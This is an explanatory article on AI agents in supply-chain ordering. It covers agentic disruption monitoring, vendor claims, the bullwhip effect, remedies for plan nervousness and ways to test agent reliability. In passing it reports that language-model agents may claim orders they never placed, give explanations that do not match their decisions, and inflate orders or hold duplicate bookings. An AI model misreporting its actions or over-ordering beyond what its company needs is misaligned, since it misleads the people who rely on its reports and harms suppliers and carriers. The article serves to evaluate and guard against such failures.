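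The agent then acts by writing to the ordering or transport system. A common failure occurs when the connection breaks after the system has accepted an order but before the agent receives confirmation. The agent tries again, and the warehouse gets two deliveries. Giving each request a unique number prevents this because the ordering system can recognise and ignore the repeat. Language models can also report orders they never placed. Detecting either error requires comparing the agent's records with those of the ordering system.

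After a supplier accepts an order, the agent has to confirm that the supplier agreed to the quantity and date and that the projected shortage is gone. In the warehouse example, this check was the last chance to correct the mistake at little cost. The agent ordered 9,000 units because it believed delivery took 100 days, but the supplier confirmed delivery in ten. Software that compares those delivery times would find the contradiction within hours, when the supplier may still cancel the order for free.

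The log should record the signal and its source, the values the agent used, the options and their costs, the result of the permission check and the outcome. It can also record which rule fired if the agent follows fixed rules, but for a learned policy it can record only the inputs and the policy version. A language model will write out reasons for its choice, but they may not be what produced it, so the inputs matter more than the explanation. If the log shows that the lead time changed from 10 to 100 at 9:14 and that the new value came from the supplier portal, a buyer can find the error in a minute and identify any other orders that used the same value.

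### If the supplier really needs 100 days

Lead times do sometimes jump, so a company that rejected implausible ones would avoid the surplus but eventually run out of stock. The next table compares the typing error with real changes in lead time.

| Check | 100 typed for 10 | Real change to 14 days | Real change to 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive whole number | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Between half and double the median | Held | Passes | Held |
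| Order no larger than 1,000 units | Held | Passes | Held |
| Delivery dates on newly confirmed orders | 10 days | 14 days | 100 days |

Only the confirmed dates distinguish the typing error from the real change to 100 days. The range and size checks can delay the agent's response to allow time to look for such evidence, but they can't replace it.

The order for 9,000 units would usually be wrong even if the 100-day delivery time were real. The warehouse's 1,000 units last ten days, assuming that orders already confirmed arrive on time. Anything it orders today arrives on day 100, so no order to this supplier can fill the 90-day gap. After that, the usual 100 units a day are enough, since each day's order still covers one day's sales. The agent's formula adds 9,000 more because it counts the missed sales as still owed, but most customers won't wait three months for their goods.

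The warehouse needs another source for 90 days. Suppose a second supplier delivers in six days at $13.50. An order at the end of day 4 arrives in time for day 11, so the agent has four days to find out whether the lead time has really changed. After that it can order one day's sales at a time, which costs 100 × $1.50 = $150 a day more than usual. If the supplier admits the typing error on day 6, the warehouse has placed three such orders and paid at most $450 extra. The loss is small mainly because the agent orders so little at a time. If the change is real, covering the whole gap costs 90 × $150 = $13,500 extra.

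### From a news article to a recommendation

News of a war, unlike the portal entry, comes without a supplier or an article number, so much of the work is finding out whether it affects the company at all. *Automating Supply Chain Disruption Monitoring via an Agentic AI Approach* (AlMahri, Xu and Brintrup, 2026) describes a system built to do this. Its seven agents run on GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, and each passes a structured record to the next.

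The first agent reads a news article, classifies the event and extracts the countries, industries and companies it affects. The second searches a database of who supplies whom and traces every affected path through four tiers of suppliers. The third searches the web for what each supplier on those paths delivers, and the fourth draws the affected network. The fifth calculates a risk score between 0 and 1 for each direct supplier. The number of affected suppliers behind a direct supplier counts for 35% of its score, a dependency ratio for 25%, the importance of those affected suppliers for 20%, and the direct supplier's position in the network and the depth of the disruption for 10% each. The score does not account for stock, so a supplier with three months of metal in stock scores the same as an otherwise identical one with three days' worth.

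The sixth agent uses the scores to draft a plan, which recommends replacing suppliers that score 0.6 or above, watching those between 0.45 and 0.59 more closely, and leaving the rest alone. A person then approves, revises or overrides the plan. If it calls for a replacement, the seventh agent searches the web for one, checks in the database that the candidate is not exposed to the same disruption, and passes the result to people for validation. The system therefore recommends responses but does not carry them out, although the paper's summary says it "responds to disruptions". Bandara and colleagues also describe it as recommending rather than acting.

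AlMahri and colleagues tested the system on 30 scenarios that two experts wrote for Tesla, Mercedes-Benz and BMW. Half were economic crises, and the rest were geopolitical events, strikes, natural disasters and cyberattacks. The scenarios used a real network of 6,495 companies. In seven scenarios, the event affected none of the carmaker's suppliers. Experts did the agents' tasks by hand to produce the correct answers. In the table, precision is the share of an agent's answers that were correct, recall is the share of correct answers that it found, and F1 combines the two.

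| Agent's task | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the article | 0.983 | 1.000 | 0.991 |
| Trace the suppliers | 1.000 | 0.975 | 0.980 |
| Score the risk | 1.000 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Draft the plan | 0.950 | 0.893 | 0.899 |

The F1 scores of 0.962 to 0.991 in the paper's summary exclude the agent that drafts the plan. AlMahri and colleagues did not score the other three agents, including the one that finds new suppliers. The scores for tracing and risk are high largely because ordinary programs search the database and do the calculations, while the language model chooses the tools and fills in the inputs. The experts also used the same risk formula and thresholds as the system, so the test measures whether the agents applied the prescribed method to the right suppliers, but not whether replacing those suppliers would have been wise.

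Most errors came from the start of the chain. When the first agent extracted the wrong names, the second found no affected paths, the fifth had nothing to score and the sixth made no decision. The risk agent's recall averaged 0.962 with a standard deviation of 0.196. Those figures match 25 perfect cases and one complete failure, though the paper lists 30 scenarios. Such a failure would look much like good news to a manager, because an empty list of affected suppliers is also the correct result when the company has no exposure.

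Human graders also scored the plan's written sections. The recommendations scored 0.910 out of 1 for how easy they were to act on, but the account of the affected network scored only 0.317 for accuracy. The low accuracy score is worrying because the system's main safeguard is a manager who reads the plan before approving it.

A full analysis took 3.83 minutes on average, ranging from 1.67 to 6.78, and cost $0.0836, or $2.51 for all 30 scenarios. AlMahri and colleagues compare this with an average of five days, which makes the system almost 1,900 times faster (7,200 minutes ÷ 3.83). The five-day figure comes from a survey of 1,800 supply chain leaders by the planning software company Kinaxis. It measures how long teams take to respond to a disruption, including approval and execution, which the 3.83 minutes leave out. The 3.83 minutes also exclude most of detection, because a person has to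 find each article and feed it in. In a live news feed, far more than seven articles in thirty would be irrelevant. The time experts took to work through the scenarios by hand could have been a fairer comparison, but the paper doesn't report it.

The researchers also ran the system on one article about Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, as if Mercedes-Benz were using it. The first agent identified both countries, flagged metals, energy and chemicals, and pointed to palladium and neon, which semiconductor makers need. The database showed no direct suppliers in either country, but it did show that Johnson Matthey, a British company that supplies Mercedes-Benz with catalysts, depends on the Russian mining company Norilsk Nickel. The web search found that Norilsk sells palladium. The system ranked Johnson Matthey and Siemens as the riskiest direct suppliers and recommended a second source of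 catalysts and more flexible contracts. It proposed the Belgian company Umicore as an alternative after finding no Russian suppliers in its supply chain.

Tracing the link to Norilsk is useful, and a buyer with only a list of direct suppliers could not do it. But the researchers chose the article knowing how events had turned out, and GPT-4o's training text probably included reports on the war and palladium. The risk scores in this case also seem to come from a simpler formula than the one in the test, weighted 70% on a supplier's position in the network and 30% on its closeness to the carmaker. The system did not compare Umicore's price, capacity or lead time with Johnson Matthey's, so Mercedes-Benz would have had a supplier to contact but would still have had to do most of the work.

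### What companies run today

C.H. Robinson also makes the largest claim about agents that do act. In June, the company announced that its technology was "autonomously handling 92%" of its fourth-party logistics shipments (C.H. Robinson, 2026). In fourth-party logistics, one company runs a customer's whole freight operation, including its dealings with carriers and other providers. C.H. Robinson says the agents cover everything from creating an order to paying the carrier, including routing, delivery and exceptions.

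This is a company's statement about its own product, and it is hard to interpret. The 92% refers to one group of customers, and the release doesn't give the number of shipments or define "handling". The word could mean that nobody touched the shipment, or that software did the standard steps and people stepped in when needed. Most shipments presumably arrive without serious trouble. If 6% ran into a serious problem (an invented figure), the company could report 92% even if people solved every one of those problems. A buyer should therefore ask what share of disrupted shipments the agents resolved alone.

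C.H. Robinson is not quite consistent about what people still do. When C.H. Robinson (2025) launched this system, the Lean AI Planner, its agents tracked shipments, processed documents and audited invoices, while staff solved complex problems. In the June release, the company promises a system that will repair itself before anyone notices a problem. Three months later, in *AI is powerful. Human expertise makes it matter*, the company's chief executive, Bozeman (2026), wrote that closed ports, changed tariffs and vanished capacity still require human judgment. All of this could be true if agents handle late trucks and people handle closed ports, but the company does not say which problems go to agents and which to people.

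A companion product, the Lean AI Engineer, looks for improvements in a customer's network, and the role of people in this process is clearer. In FreightWaves' *C.H. Robinson’s next AI step*, the executive in charge gives the example of a customer who sends three part-loads a week to the same destination. The software suggests one full truck instead, leaving the decision to the customer. Computer Weekly's *Tracking AI in the supply chain* repeats the 92% figure without an independent check and quotes a Gartner analyst who places AI at the "peak of inflated expectations".

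Some of the company's other agents work in sales, and one has handled over 1.5 million price quotes, according to FreightWaves' *C.H. Robinson deploys a suite of AI agents into Navisphere*. In October, The STAT Trade Times' *C.H. Robinson launches AI agents to reduce global freight delays* (2026) reported that new agents for international freight cut quoting time from days to minutes. Faster quotes may win customers, but they don't show how fast an agent reacts when a container misses its ship.

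The World Economic Forum's *Why autonomous orchestration is the next frontier in supply chain management* (2025) cites Economist Impact research in which about 40% of companies already used agentic AI. SAP says 90% of AI use cases are still in pilot mode, and the consultancy BCG finds no logistics company that runs as a connected, autonomous enterprise. These findings for the wider industry can all be true, because a company with a single agent in one warehouse counts as a user. All three come from organisations that promote or sell this kind of automation, so none is neutral.

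Vendors mostly describe a similar division of work. In Microsoft's *From intelligence to impact* (2026), agents monitor conditions and initiate actions, while people remain responsible for oversight, exceptions and strategic decisions. But a disruption is an exception almost by definition, so this division doesn't settle how much of the response an agent may carry out.

SAP's account draws on interviews with six unnamed companies. An agricultural equipment maker has deployed more than 1,000 agents for planning and coordination. A chemicals company found that expanding its use of AI depended less on technical performance than on whether people could understand and trust the results, so it tightened human review and is increasing the agents' autonomy in stages. A car electronics company requires that planners be able to trace the reasoning behind a recommendation before they rely on it. The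 largest improvement in reaction time that SAP reports is about 95%, none of which it attributes to an agent. That improvement came at a car electronics and software company that centralised electronics ordering for about 30 plants and redesigned how it manages crises.

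## Keeping the agent from reacting to noise

A plausibility check holds back a reported lead time of 100 days but passes a report that a warehouse sold 140 units yesterday instead of the usual 100. The sales figure is correct, but it may only reflect normal daily variation. An agent that reacts to every such change can do worse than one that ignores most of them.

A hypothetical warehouse sells 100 units a day on average and orders every evening from a supplier who delivers in three days. Its agent keeps the total of stock and outstanding orders at four days' demand, three days for the lead time and one until the next order. It estimates demand by averaging the last four days' sales. If one day brings 140 sales, the average rises to 110 and the target from 400 to 440. The agent therefore orders 180 units, 140 to replace those sold and 40 to reach the higher target. Four days later, the busy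 day drops out of the average, the target falls back to 400 and the agent orders only 60. A single day with 40 extra sales has led to one order 80 above normal and another 40 below. If the agent had kept its target at 400, it would have ordered 140 and then gone back to 100.

If the supplier's agent works the same way, it sends still larger swings to the next company. This growth in order swings from the customer back towards the factory is called the bullwhip effect. Disney and Lambrecht (2008), in *On replenishment rules, forecasting and the bullwhip effect in supply chains*, measured it at a European lighting manufacturer, using the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). For products sold in the smaller markets, the coefficient was 0.76 for weekly sales, 1.20 for shipments to the local warehouses and 2.21 for shipments one stage further up. In the large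 markets, where a central warehouse regularly allocated stock to each sales organisation, the effect was much weaker or absent.

### Four causes of growing swings

*Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) starts with a retailer who does not amplify changes in demand. Average demand is stable, so the retailer has no reason to re-estimate it. The supplier can always deliver after the same lead time, placing an order costs nothing, and the price never changes. The best policy is then to refill to a fixed target every period, so each order equals the last period's sales. Lee and colleagues derive their four causes of amplification by dropping these conditions one at a time.

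If demand shifts over time, the retailer updates its forecast and moves its target, as the warehouse's agent did. If supply may run short, buyers order more than they need in the hope of getting a larger share. If each order has a fixed cost, the retailer lets demand build up and orders in batches, so the supplier gets a large order followed by periods with none. And if the price changes, the retailer stocks up when the price is low. In one of the paper's examples, a retailer restocks to 100 units at the low price but only to 30 at the high one, so it orders nothing for several periods after a discount.

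An agent makes orders cheaper to place, which reduces batching. Lee and colleagues describe how computerised ordering at the drug wholesaler McKesson led to smaller, more frequent orders and less distortion. But an agent can also update forecasts and notice shortages and discounts faster than a buyer could, which may increase distortion.

An agent that reasons better will not necessarily amplify orders less. The bullwhip effect, in which orders vary more than sales, is often taught with the "beer game", where four players each run one tier of a supply chain and see only their neighbours' orders. Sterman (1989) blamed the players' mistakes, such as forgetting goods they had already ordered. Lee and colleagues accept that such mistakes happen but show that the effect also occurs when buyers make none. In their model, high sales tend to follow high sales, so buyers are right to order more after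 a busy period, yet their orders still vary more than sales. Part of the amplification is therefore a sensible response by each company to what it knows.

*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) reports that teams of identical language-model agents also produced the bullwhip effect, even when demand was transparent to them, although their orders varied much less than those of human players. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* uses the term "agent bullwhip" for a different effect, the growing differences between repeated runs on the same demand.

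### How much an average of recent days amplifies orders

*Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain* (2000) is the standard reference for the size of the first cause, and Chen, Drezner and colleagues give the derivation in *The Bullwhip Effect*. Like the warehouse, their retailer averages demand over the last p periods and multiplies by L to get its target. Here L is the lead time plus one period, so a three-day lead time with daily orders gives L = 4.

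Suppose D is the latest day's demand and D′ the demand of the day that has just dropped out of the average. The average changes by (D − D′)/p and the target by L times as much, so

order = D + (L/p) × (D − D′) = (1 + L/p) × D − (L/p) × D′

If demand on different days is independent, the variance of the order is (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² times the variance of demand. Multiplied out, this gives

order variance ÷ demand variance ≥ 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

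The two sides are equal if the target contains no safety stock. If the retailer also keeps re-estimating its safety stock from recent forecast errors, its orders vary somewhat more.

For L = 4, the bound is 5 when the agent averages four days and 1.48 when it averages twenty. Five times the variance means swings about 2.2 times as wide (√5 ≈ 2.2). If the agent used only the newest day (p = 1), the bound would be 41. After the day with 140 sales, it would set its target at 560 and order 300 units, and after the next normal day it would try to return 60.

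The derivation assumes that a retailer can return excess stock to its supplier at no cost. Few suppliers would agree to this, but Chen and colleagues found in simulations that the assumption has little effect on the results. The derivation also assumes a fixed lead time and an order in every period. The same bound holds for the combined orders of many retailers who all forecast this way, so adding retailers does not average out the amplification.

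The bound depends only on the ratio L/p, so speeding up an agent can raise it sharply if the averaging setting isn't adjusted. Suppose the warehouse starts ordering every hour, day and night. L becomes 73 hours (3 × 24 + 1). If the setting is still "average the last 20 observations", the agent averages twenty hours instead of twenty days, and the bound rises from 1.48 to about 35. If the average still covers twenty days, or 480 hours, the bound falls slightly, to 1.35. An agent can therefore order every hour without raising the bound, as long as its average still covers the same number of days.

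The next table extends the calculation to three tiers, each with L = 4. In the "orders" columns, each tier forecasts from the orders it receives, so the ratios multiply. In the "sales" columns, every tier also sees the retailer's sales and uses the same average, so the lead times add but the ratios don't multiply.

| Order variance ÷ demand variance | p = 4, orders | p = 4, sales | p = 20, orders | p = 20, sales |
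|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 5 | 5 | 1.48 | 1.48 |
| Wholesaler | 25 | 13 | 2.19 | 2.12 |
| Distributor | 125 | 25 | 3.24 | 2.92 |

Sharing sales data is the best-known remedy for the bullwhip effect. It cuts the distributor's figure by four fifths with a four-day average, but by only a tenth with a twenty-day average. Lengthening the average helps more than sharing data here, and a company can do it on its own.

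More sophisticated forecasting can make an agent react more to noise. Chen and colleagues show that a retailer who looks for a trend in demand when there is none places more variable orders than one who doesn't look. Simchi-Levi makes a more general claim in *Analysis of Inventory Models with Limited Demand Information*, that more complicated forecasting techniques increase variability more. These results concern simple statistical forecasts, and a well-tested learned model may do better, but a company buying one should ask for the variance of its orders as well as the accuracy of its forecasts.

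A long average reacts too slowly when demand really changes. If sales rise permanently to 140 a day, the four-day average catches up in four days. After five days the twenty-day average has reached only 110, which gives a target of 440 when the warehouse needs 560. Smoother orders also don't necessarily reduce costs. *Order Volatility and Supply Chain Costs* (Chen and Samroengraja, 2004) compared two ways for retailers to order from a shared warehouse and found that the one with less volatile orders often did not have the lower total cost.

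Speed can also reduce the bullwhip effect by shortening the lead time L. Disney and Lambrecht mention a British grocery chain with modern IT in which information took 16 days to travel up the supply chain, almost as long as the 19 days the goods took to come down. Agents that pass orders on within minutes could remove much of that delay.

### Changes to orders already sent

A second problem with frequent replanning is that the plan keeps changing after other people have begun to act on it. Planners call this nervousness. *Revisiting Rescheduling* (Li and Disney, 2017) reproduces the quantities that a real company gave its supplier in three successive weeks.

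| For delivery in | Announced in week 1 | Announced in week 2 | Announced in week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 3 | 2,160 | 5,940 | 5,400 (firm order) |
| Week 4 | 4,860 | 7,020 | 5,940 |
| Week 5 | 8,100 | 8,100 | 8,100 |
| Week 8 | 0 | 7,020 | 7,020 |

One week before delivery, the supplier learned that it would need almost three times as many units as it had been told. It could pay for overtime and express freight, or keep extra stock. When the company then took 540 fewer, those units stayed in the supplier's warehouse. Li and Disney point out that suppliers may be unable to measure this cost or charge it to the customer, but someone in the supply chain still bears it. A driver who loses a load because an agent found a cheaper truck an hour before pickup also bears a cost. Unless the contract includes a cancellation fee, the agent's calculation includes the saving but leaves out the driver's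 loss.

Some schedule changes grow when planning software translates them into orders for parts. *Sources and Propagation of Schedule Volatility in an MRP System* (Greenwood, 2001), a study of production schedules at the aerospace manufacturer Hamilton Sundstrand, identifies lot sizes as a possible cause. If a company buys a part in lots of 500 and its need rises from 500 to 501, the software orders a second lot. If the need falls back to 500 the next day, the software cancels that lot.

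IESE Insight, a publication of the Spanish business school IESE, describes a company that frequently rescheduled open orders and updated their lead times. This made the lead times longer and more erratic, and the company built up a backlog and delivered late. Planners responded to the backlog with ad hoc measures that could make it worse. An agent that revises its lead times after every late delivery and then reorders could plausibly repeat this cycle much faster than people did.

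The usual remedy is a frozen period, meaning the agent may not change orders due within the next few days. According to Li and Disney's review, researchers consider freezing the most effective remedy for factories that make products in several stages, although it can also cause nervousness. A likely reason is that changes pile up behind the frozen period and come through together. The review doesn't quantify the benefits. *A Comparison of Strategies to Dampen Nervousness in MRP Systems* tests five remedies but leaves out uncertain demand, supply and lead times, which are most of what an agent reacts to.

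The extra safety stock that freezing requires is easier to estimate. An order that nobody can change for three days has to cover three more days of unknown demand, so a frozen period counts as extra lead time in the safety stock formula. For the warehouse with z × σ = 66 and daily planning, a three-day freeze raises safety stock from 114 units to 162 (66 × √6) with the nearby supplier and from 355 to 373 (66 × √32) with the overseas supplier. Freezing therefore adds little safety stock where lead times are long, which is also where suppliers need the most notice.

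A contract can also tighten the limits in steps. Lee and colleagues describe one kind used by computer and retail companies, in which the buyer sends a first forecast 18 weeks before delivery. Four weeks later, the buyer may change the forecast by up to 30%. After another four weeks, it may change the new figure by up to 15%, and the result becomes the order. A buyer who starts with 1,000 units can end up ordering between 595 (1,000 × 0.7 × 0.85) and 1,495 (1,000 × 1.3 × 1.15), and the supplier has the final number ten weeks before delivery. An agent could work within such limits if separate software enforced them.

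### Thresholds, smoothing, second signals and a charge for changes

Freezing blocks every change near the delivery date, important or not. The other remedies try to separate the changes worth making from the rest.

With a threshold, the agent does nothing until a change reaches a set size. If the warehouse averages sales over twenty days and ignores target changes below 20 units, the day with 140 sales moves the target by only 8, and the agent just replaces what it sold. The threshold prevents many small corrections that later ones would cancel. It also delays the response to slow changes, and a careless design can prevent that response entirely. If demand grows by one unit a day, the target rises by four units a day. An agent that compares today's target with yesterday's never detects a change of 20, and after a month its target is 120 units too low. If it compares today's target with the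 last one it acted on, it responds every five days.

The choice of what the threshold measures also matters. A tolerance in days could have filtered out the message about the pump factory's late motors, whereas a threshold in projected cost or shortage would have let it through. The energy-aware scheduling experiment suggests that even a fairly high threshold may do little harm.

An agent can smooth its response in two ways. The first is to average over a longer period or, for learned forecasts, to average several models. *On Forecast Stability* (2023) lists averaging models among the ways to keep forecasts from jumping. The second is to correct only part of any gap between actual and target stock in each period. If a warehouse is 40 units short of its target and corrects a quarter of the gap each day, it orders 10 extra units today, 7.5 tomorrow, and so on. This prevents abrupt orders, but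 stock takes longer to recover, so the warehouse must hold more of it.

Disney, Hoshiko and colleagues give formulas for this trade-off in *Removing bullwhip from Lexmark's toner operations*. If the agent corrects 1/T of the gap each period, the order variance is 1/(2T − 1) times the demand variance, and the stock variance is [1 + lead time + (T − 1)²/(2T − 1)] times the demand variance. Both formulas assume independent demand with a known average, and the table uses a lead time of zero.

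| Share of the gap corrected | Order variance ÷ demand variance | Stock variance ÷ demand variance |
|---|---|---|
| All (T = 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half (T = 2) | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| A quarter (T = 4) | 0.14 | 2.29 |

Reducing the agent's response from full to half removes two thirds of the order variance and increases stock variance by a third. Reducing it further, to a quarter, removes much less order variance and adds much more stock variance.

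The printer company Lexmark began using such a rule in 2011 to plan its toner production. It had previously tied its safety stock to the current forecast, so every change in the forecast changed both the expected demand and the buffer. Order variance was 5.4 times demand variance, and stock variance was 27.3 times demand variance. Under the new rule, order variance fell to 0.94 times demand variance and stock variance to 2.15 times. Both could fall because the old rule was far from the best available trade-off between them.

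Smoothing probably accounts for only part of the improvement. Lexmark also introduced new planning software and new forecasts, and it levelled the pace of the assembly plants that used the toner. A planner checked the data and the proposed quantities every week, so the results reflect human review as well as the rule. The swings returned for a while in late 2012. Several of the people who reported the results worked at Lexmark.

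A third option is to wait for a second signal. This prevents responses to false alarms but delays responses to real ones, so its value depends on how long the remedies stay available. Suppose a factory receives 20 reports of late trucks a month, and 6 are false. The agent waits an hour for confirmation and identifies 5 of the false reports, which avoids 5 unnecessary transfers at $1,200 each and saves $6,000. In one of the 14 real cases, the agent misses the transfer deadline while waiting, and the factory pays $4,500 for a van, $3,300 more than the transfer. The net saving is $2,700. With two such cases a month, waiting would lose $600. An agent that has the deadlines can avoid most of this loss by waiting only while the cheapest remedy is still available.

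The second signal should come from a different source than the first. Two estimates of a late arrival from the same tracking device count as one signal because a fault in the device affects both, so a call to the driver is better evidence than a second estimate.

Finally, a company can include a charge for each change to the plan in the costs the agent minimises. According to Li and Disney, Carlson and colleagues proposed this for factories in 1979. In their method, the software assigns a higher cost to setting up a machine at a time that was not in the previous schedule than to keeping a scheduled setup. With a charge of $100 per rebooked truck, an agent ignores an alternative that saves $60 but still rebooks a truck to keep a production line running. The charge prevents changes that aren't worth the trouble they cause, but it also means the agent makes small improvements later or not at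 all.

Charging the agent for each change to the plan works only if the charge is about right, and Li and Disney note that researchers have no established way to calculate the cost of nervousness. Cancellation fees, the supplier's overtime and the driver's lost earnings are a reasonable start. The charge should also rise as the scheduled date approaches, since moving next month's truck hardly bothers anyone. A frozen period is equivalent to a charge so high that no saving justifies a change.

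### When many companies' agents answer the same event

All these remedies apply to one company's agent, but suppliers and carriers face the combined decisions of many companies. Planning software has caused orders to bunch together for decades. Lee and colleagues report that most assembly plants with monthly planning cycles ran their planning software and sent their orders at almost the same time. Some manufacturers received more than 70% of a month's orders in its last week.

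Their formulas show how much the timing of retailers' orders affects the variation in a supplier's daily total. In an invented example, twenty retailers each sell an average of 100 units a day, with a standard deviation of 40, and order once every five days, so their supplier ships an average of 2,000 units a day. The standard deviation of the daily total is 179 units if four retailers order each day, 912 if each retailer's order day is random, and 4,004 if all twenty order on the same day. Total demand is the same in all three cases. The supplier can get close to the first case by assigning order days, and Procter & Gamble reserved fixed delivery slots at its customers' gates for this purpose.

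Agents that order daily or hourly remove this bunching by date, but an event that reaches them all at once could bring it back. Suppose a port closes at 9:00, 30 companies each need a truck to move a container from another port, and 12 trucks are free. Planners would spend the day phoning around, while agents might book all 12 trucks by 9:02. Eighteen companies go without in both cases, so speed affects only which ones. Competition for the trucks also changes how much speed matters to each company. In the late-truck example, the transfer was available until 16:00 whatever other companies did. When many companies want the same remedy, how long it stays available depends on how fast their agents are, and an agent that waits for a second signal may find the trucks gone.

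If the agents also book two trucks each and cancel one later, the carriers receive 60 requests for 12 trucks, and some trucks stand idle until the cancellations arrive. This scenario is conjecture, and so is the idea that agents built on the same language model would all pick the same carrier. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* studied agents along one supply chain, so its results don't show what competing companies' agents would do.

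A retailer can gain by over-ordering in a shortage. Suppose a factory can make 1,000 units, ten retailers need 120 each, and the factory divides its output in proportion to their orders. If all of them order 120, each gets 100. If one orders 147 while the others order 120, it gets all it needs (1,000 × 147 ÷ 1,227 ≈ 120), and the others get 98 each. If all ten order 147, each gets 100 again, but orders now total 1,470 units instead of 1,200, and the factory may build capacity for demand that doesn't exist.

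Lee and colleagues prove for a model of this kind that retailers who minimise their own costs order more than they would if supply were certain. An optimizing agent given the allocation rule could therefore inflate its orders without being told to. In the model, this inflation is limited because the factory may make enough to deliver everything the retailers ordered. Generous cancellation terms weaken that limit, and an agent that can cancel within seconds of a report that supply is sufficient would weaken it further, although this last point is again an inference.

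General Motors, Texas Instruments and Hewlett-Packard discouraged inflated orders by dividing scarce products according to past sales, so a larger order no longer brought a larger share. A supplier can also show customers its real stock and capacity so they don't panic over shortages that don't exist. A buyer can forbid its agent to order more than the company needs or to hold two bookings for one shipment. But as long as the supplier allocates by order size, a buyer that needs 120 units might receive only 98 if its agent orders 120, and all 120 if its agent orders 147.

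## Testing whether the agent decides reliably on its own

Thresholds and smoothing protect an agent from noise in its data, but a language model also adds noise of its own. Suppose the warehouse that sells 100 units a day uses such a model to place the evening order, and someone runs it twenty times with the same figures. In this invented example, it orders 100 units seventeen times, 140 twice and 400 once. A company that tested the agent only once would probably have seen the order for 100 and started using it.

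Before letting an agent act without review, a company can test it by replaying past events, running it alongside human planners without letting it act, and repeating identical runs to see how much the results vary and how bad the worst one is. Repeated runs add little for fixed rules and most optimizers, which give the same answer every time, but a language model needs all three tests.

### Replaying past events

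In a replay, the company feeds the agent the messages of a past month in their original order and records what it would have done. For the late truck, the agent gets the carrier's 13:00 message and no information that came later. This can be difficult because business software often overwrites old values. Once a clerk has changed a delivery date from Thursday to Friday, the database may contain only Friday, and a replay based on that record can't test how the agent responds to the delay. The company needs the original messages or a log of every change.

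Records also show only the results of the decisions people made. If a warehouse had 60 units left and customers wanted 100, the records show 60 sales. An agent that would have stocked 100 then appears to have bought 40 units nobody wanted. If the agent orders a transfer that nobody ordered at the time, someone has to estimate when it would have arrived.

A language model may have read about the event during training, as GPT-4o probably had in the test that used the invasion of Ukraine. Events after the model's training are a fairer test. Most months contain few serious data errors, so the company should plant some, such as a lead time entered as 100 days instead of 10, a message that arrives twice or a data feed that stops.

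The choice of months to replay can decide the result, because a quiet year would favor an optimizer and a series of crises would favor a language model. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) compared optimization with language models on 1,320 test cases. Optimization did better when lead times were long and fixed, and it did not mistake noise for a pattern. Language models did better when lead times were random or demand shifted suddenly. A pipeline that passed the optimizer's result to a language model did best overall.

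### Running the agent beside the planners

In a shadow run, the agent receives live data and records what it would do, but it cannot send anything. Unlike a replay, this also tests whether the data arrive on time and in the right format. The planners should decide before they see the agent's proposals. Otherwise they might follow the proposals, and their agreement with the agent would prove little.

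Suppose the agent and the planners agree on 940 of 1,000 decisions in a month, and a buyer checks the other 60 a few weeks later. The agent's choice would have been cheaper in 30 cases, made no difference in 20, and cost $15,000 more in total in the remaining 10. A single order accounts for $12,000 of that. Knowing about this order is more useful than knowing the 94% agreement rate, and the company should understand it before letting the agent act, even if the 30 better choices would have saved more.

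A shadow run cannot, however, show how the agent would handle the consequences of its own mistakes. Only the planners' orders take effect, so the agent starts every day from a situation the planners created. If it proposes 300 units too many on Monday, nobody orders them, and on Tuesday it sees normal stock again. Acting alone, it would have faced Tuesday with 300 surplus units on the way, and might have corrected the mistake or made it worse. Testing this requires a simulation in which the agent's own orders take effect, or a live trial with small amounts at stake.

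### How many runs are enough

To measure how much an agent's decisions vary, a company has to repeat a simulation with everything else unchanged. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), which simulates a year of running online stores, generates all its random customer behaviour from a fixed starting number, so runs are exactly reproducible. A company can do the same with its own simulation. If two runs with identical demand end differently, the agent caused the difference.

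The number of runs limits which failures a test can find. An agent that fails badly in one run out of 20 will get through 30 runs without a failure about 21% of the time (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21). For a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 100 runs, a company needs about 300 runs. That many long simulations with an expensive model are costly, but a single ordering decision can be repeated thousands of times cheaply. This is worth doing because an agent that reorders 10,000 articles a day and gets one order in 100 badly wrong places about 100 bad orders a day.

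Tests should report an agent's worst run as well as its average across runs. Suppose one agent costs a company $1,000 in every run, and another costs $500 in each of 29 runs and $12,000 in the thirtieth. The second has the lower average, at about $883, but a company that cannot afford a $12,000 mistake should choose the first.

### Language models in the Beer Game

*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, by Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, tests language models by having them play the Beer Game repeatedly. In the game, a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each order once a week, and only the retailer sees customer demand. An order takes one week to reach the supplier, and the goods take two more weeks to arrive. Each case of beer in stock costs 0.50 a week, and each case a player owes costs 1.00. Customers want four cases a week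 for the first four weeks and eight a week after that.

Each model played 30 games of 25 weeks, with a separate agent managing each of the four tiers. The table shows the chain's total cost when the agents ran without extra help.

| Model | Mean cost | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation | Worst of 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 406 | 26% | 2,847 |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 1,772 | 45% | 8,644 |
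| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 2,103 | 52% | 8,912 |

Qwen-3 4B, a small model that a company can download and run on its own computers, performed better than the two larger models. But its worst run still cost 1.8 times its average, even though demand, rules and instructions were the same every time. GPT-5 mini's worst run cost 2.2 times its average.

An agent whose results vary little can still perform badly. In shorter games of 20 weeks, the older GPT-4o mini had the lowest coefficient of variation of the models compared, 13%, but its average cost was 7,093, more than three times that of GPT-5 mini. Two other models, Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1-0528, broke basic ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases, which a company would want to know before connecting them to an ordering system.

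The paper's best-known result is a cost reduction of up to 80% compared with teams of human players, who were more than 100 students at Georgia Tech. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues argue from earlier research that students and experienced managers get similar results in this game. The next table lists costs for the 20-week game.

| Player | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Mean of 11 student teams | 3,207 |
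| GPT-5 mini, without extra help | 2,142 |
| Median student team | 1,735 |
| Best student team | 696 |
| Best agents, with a spending cap and shared demand data | 652 |

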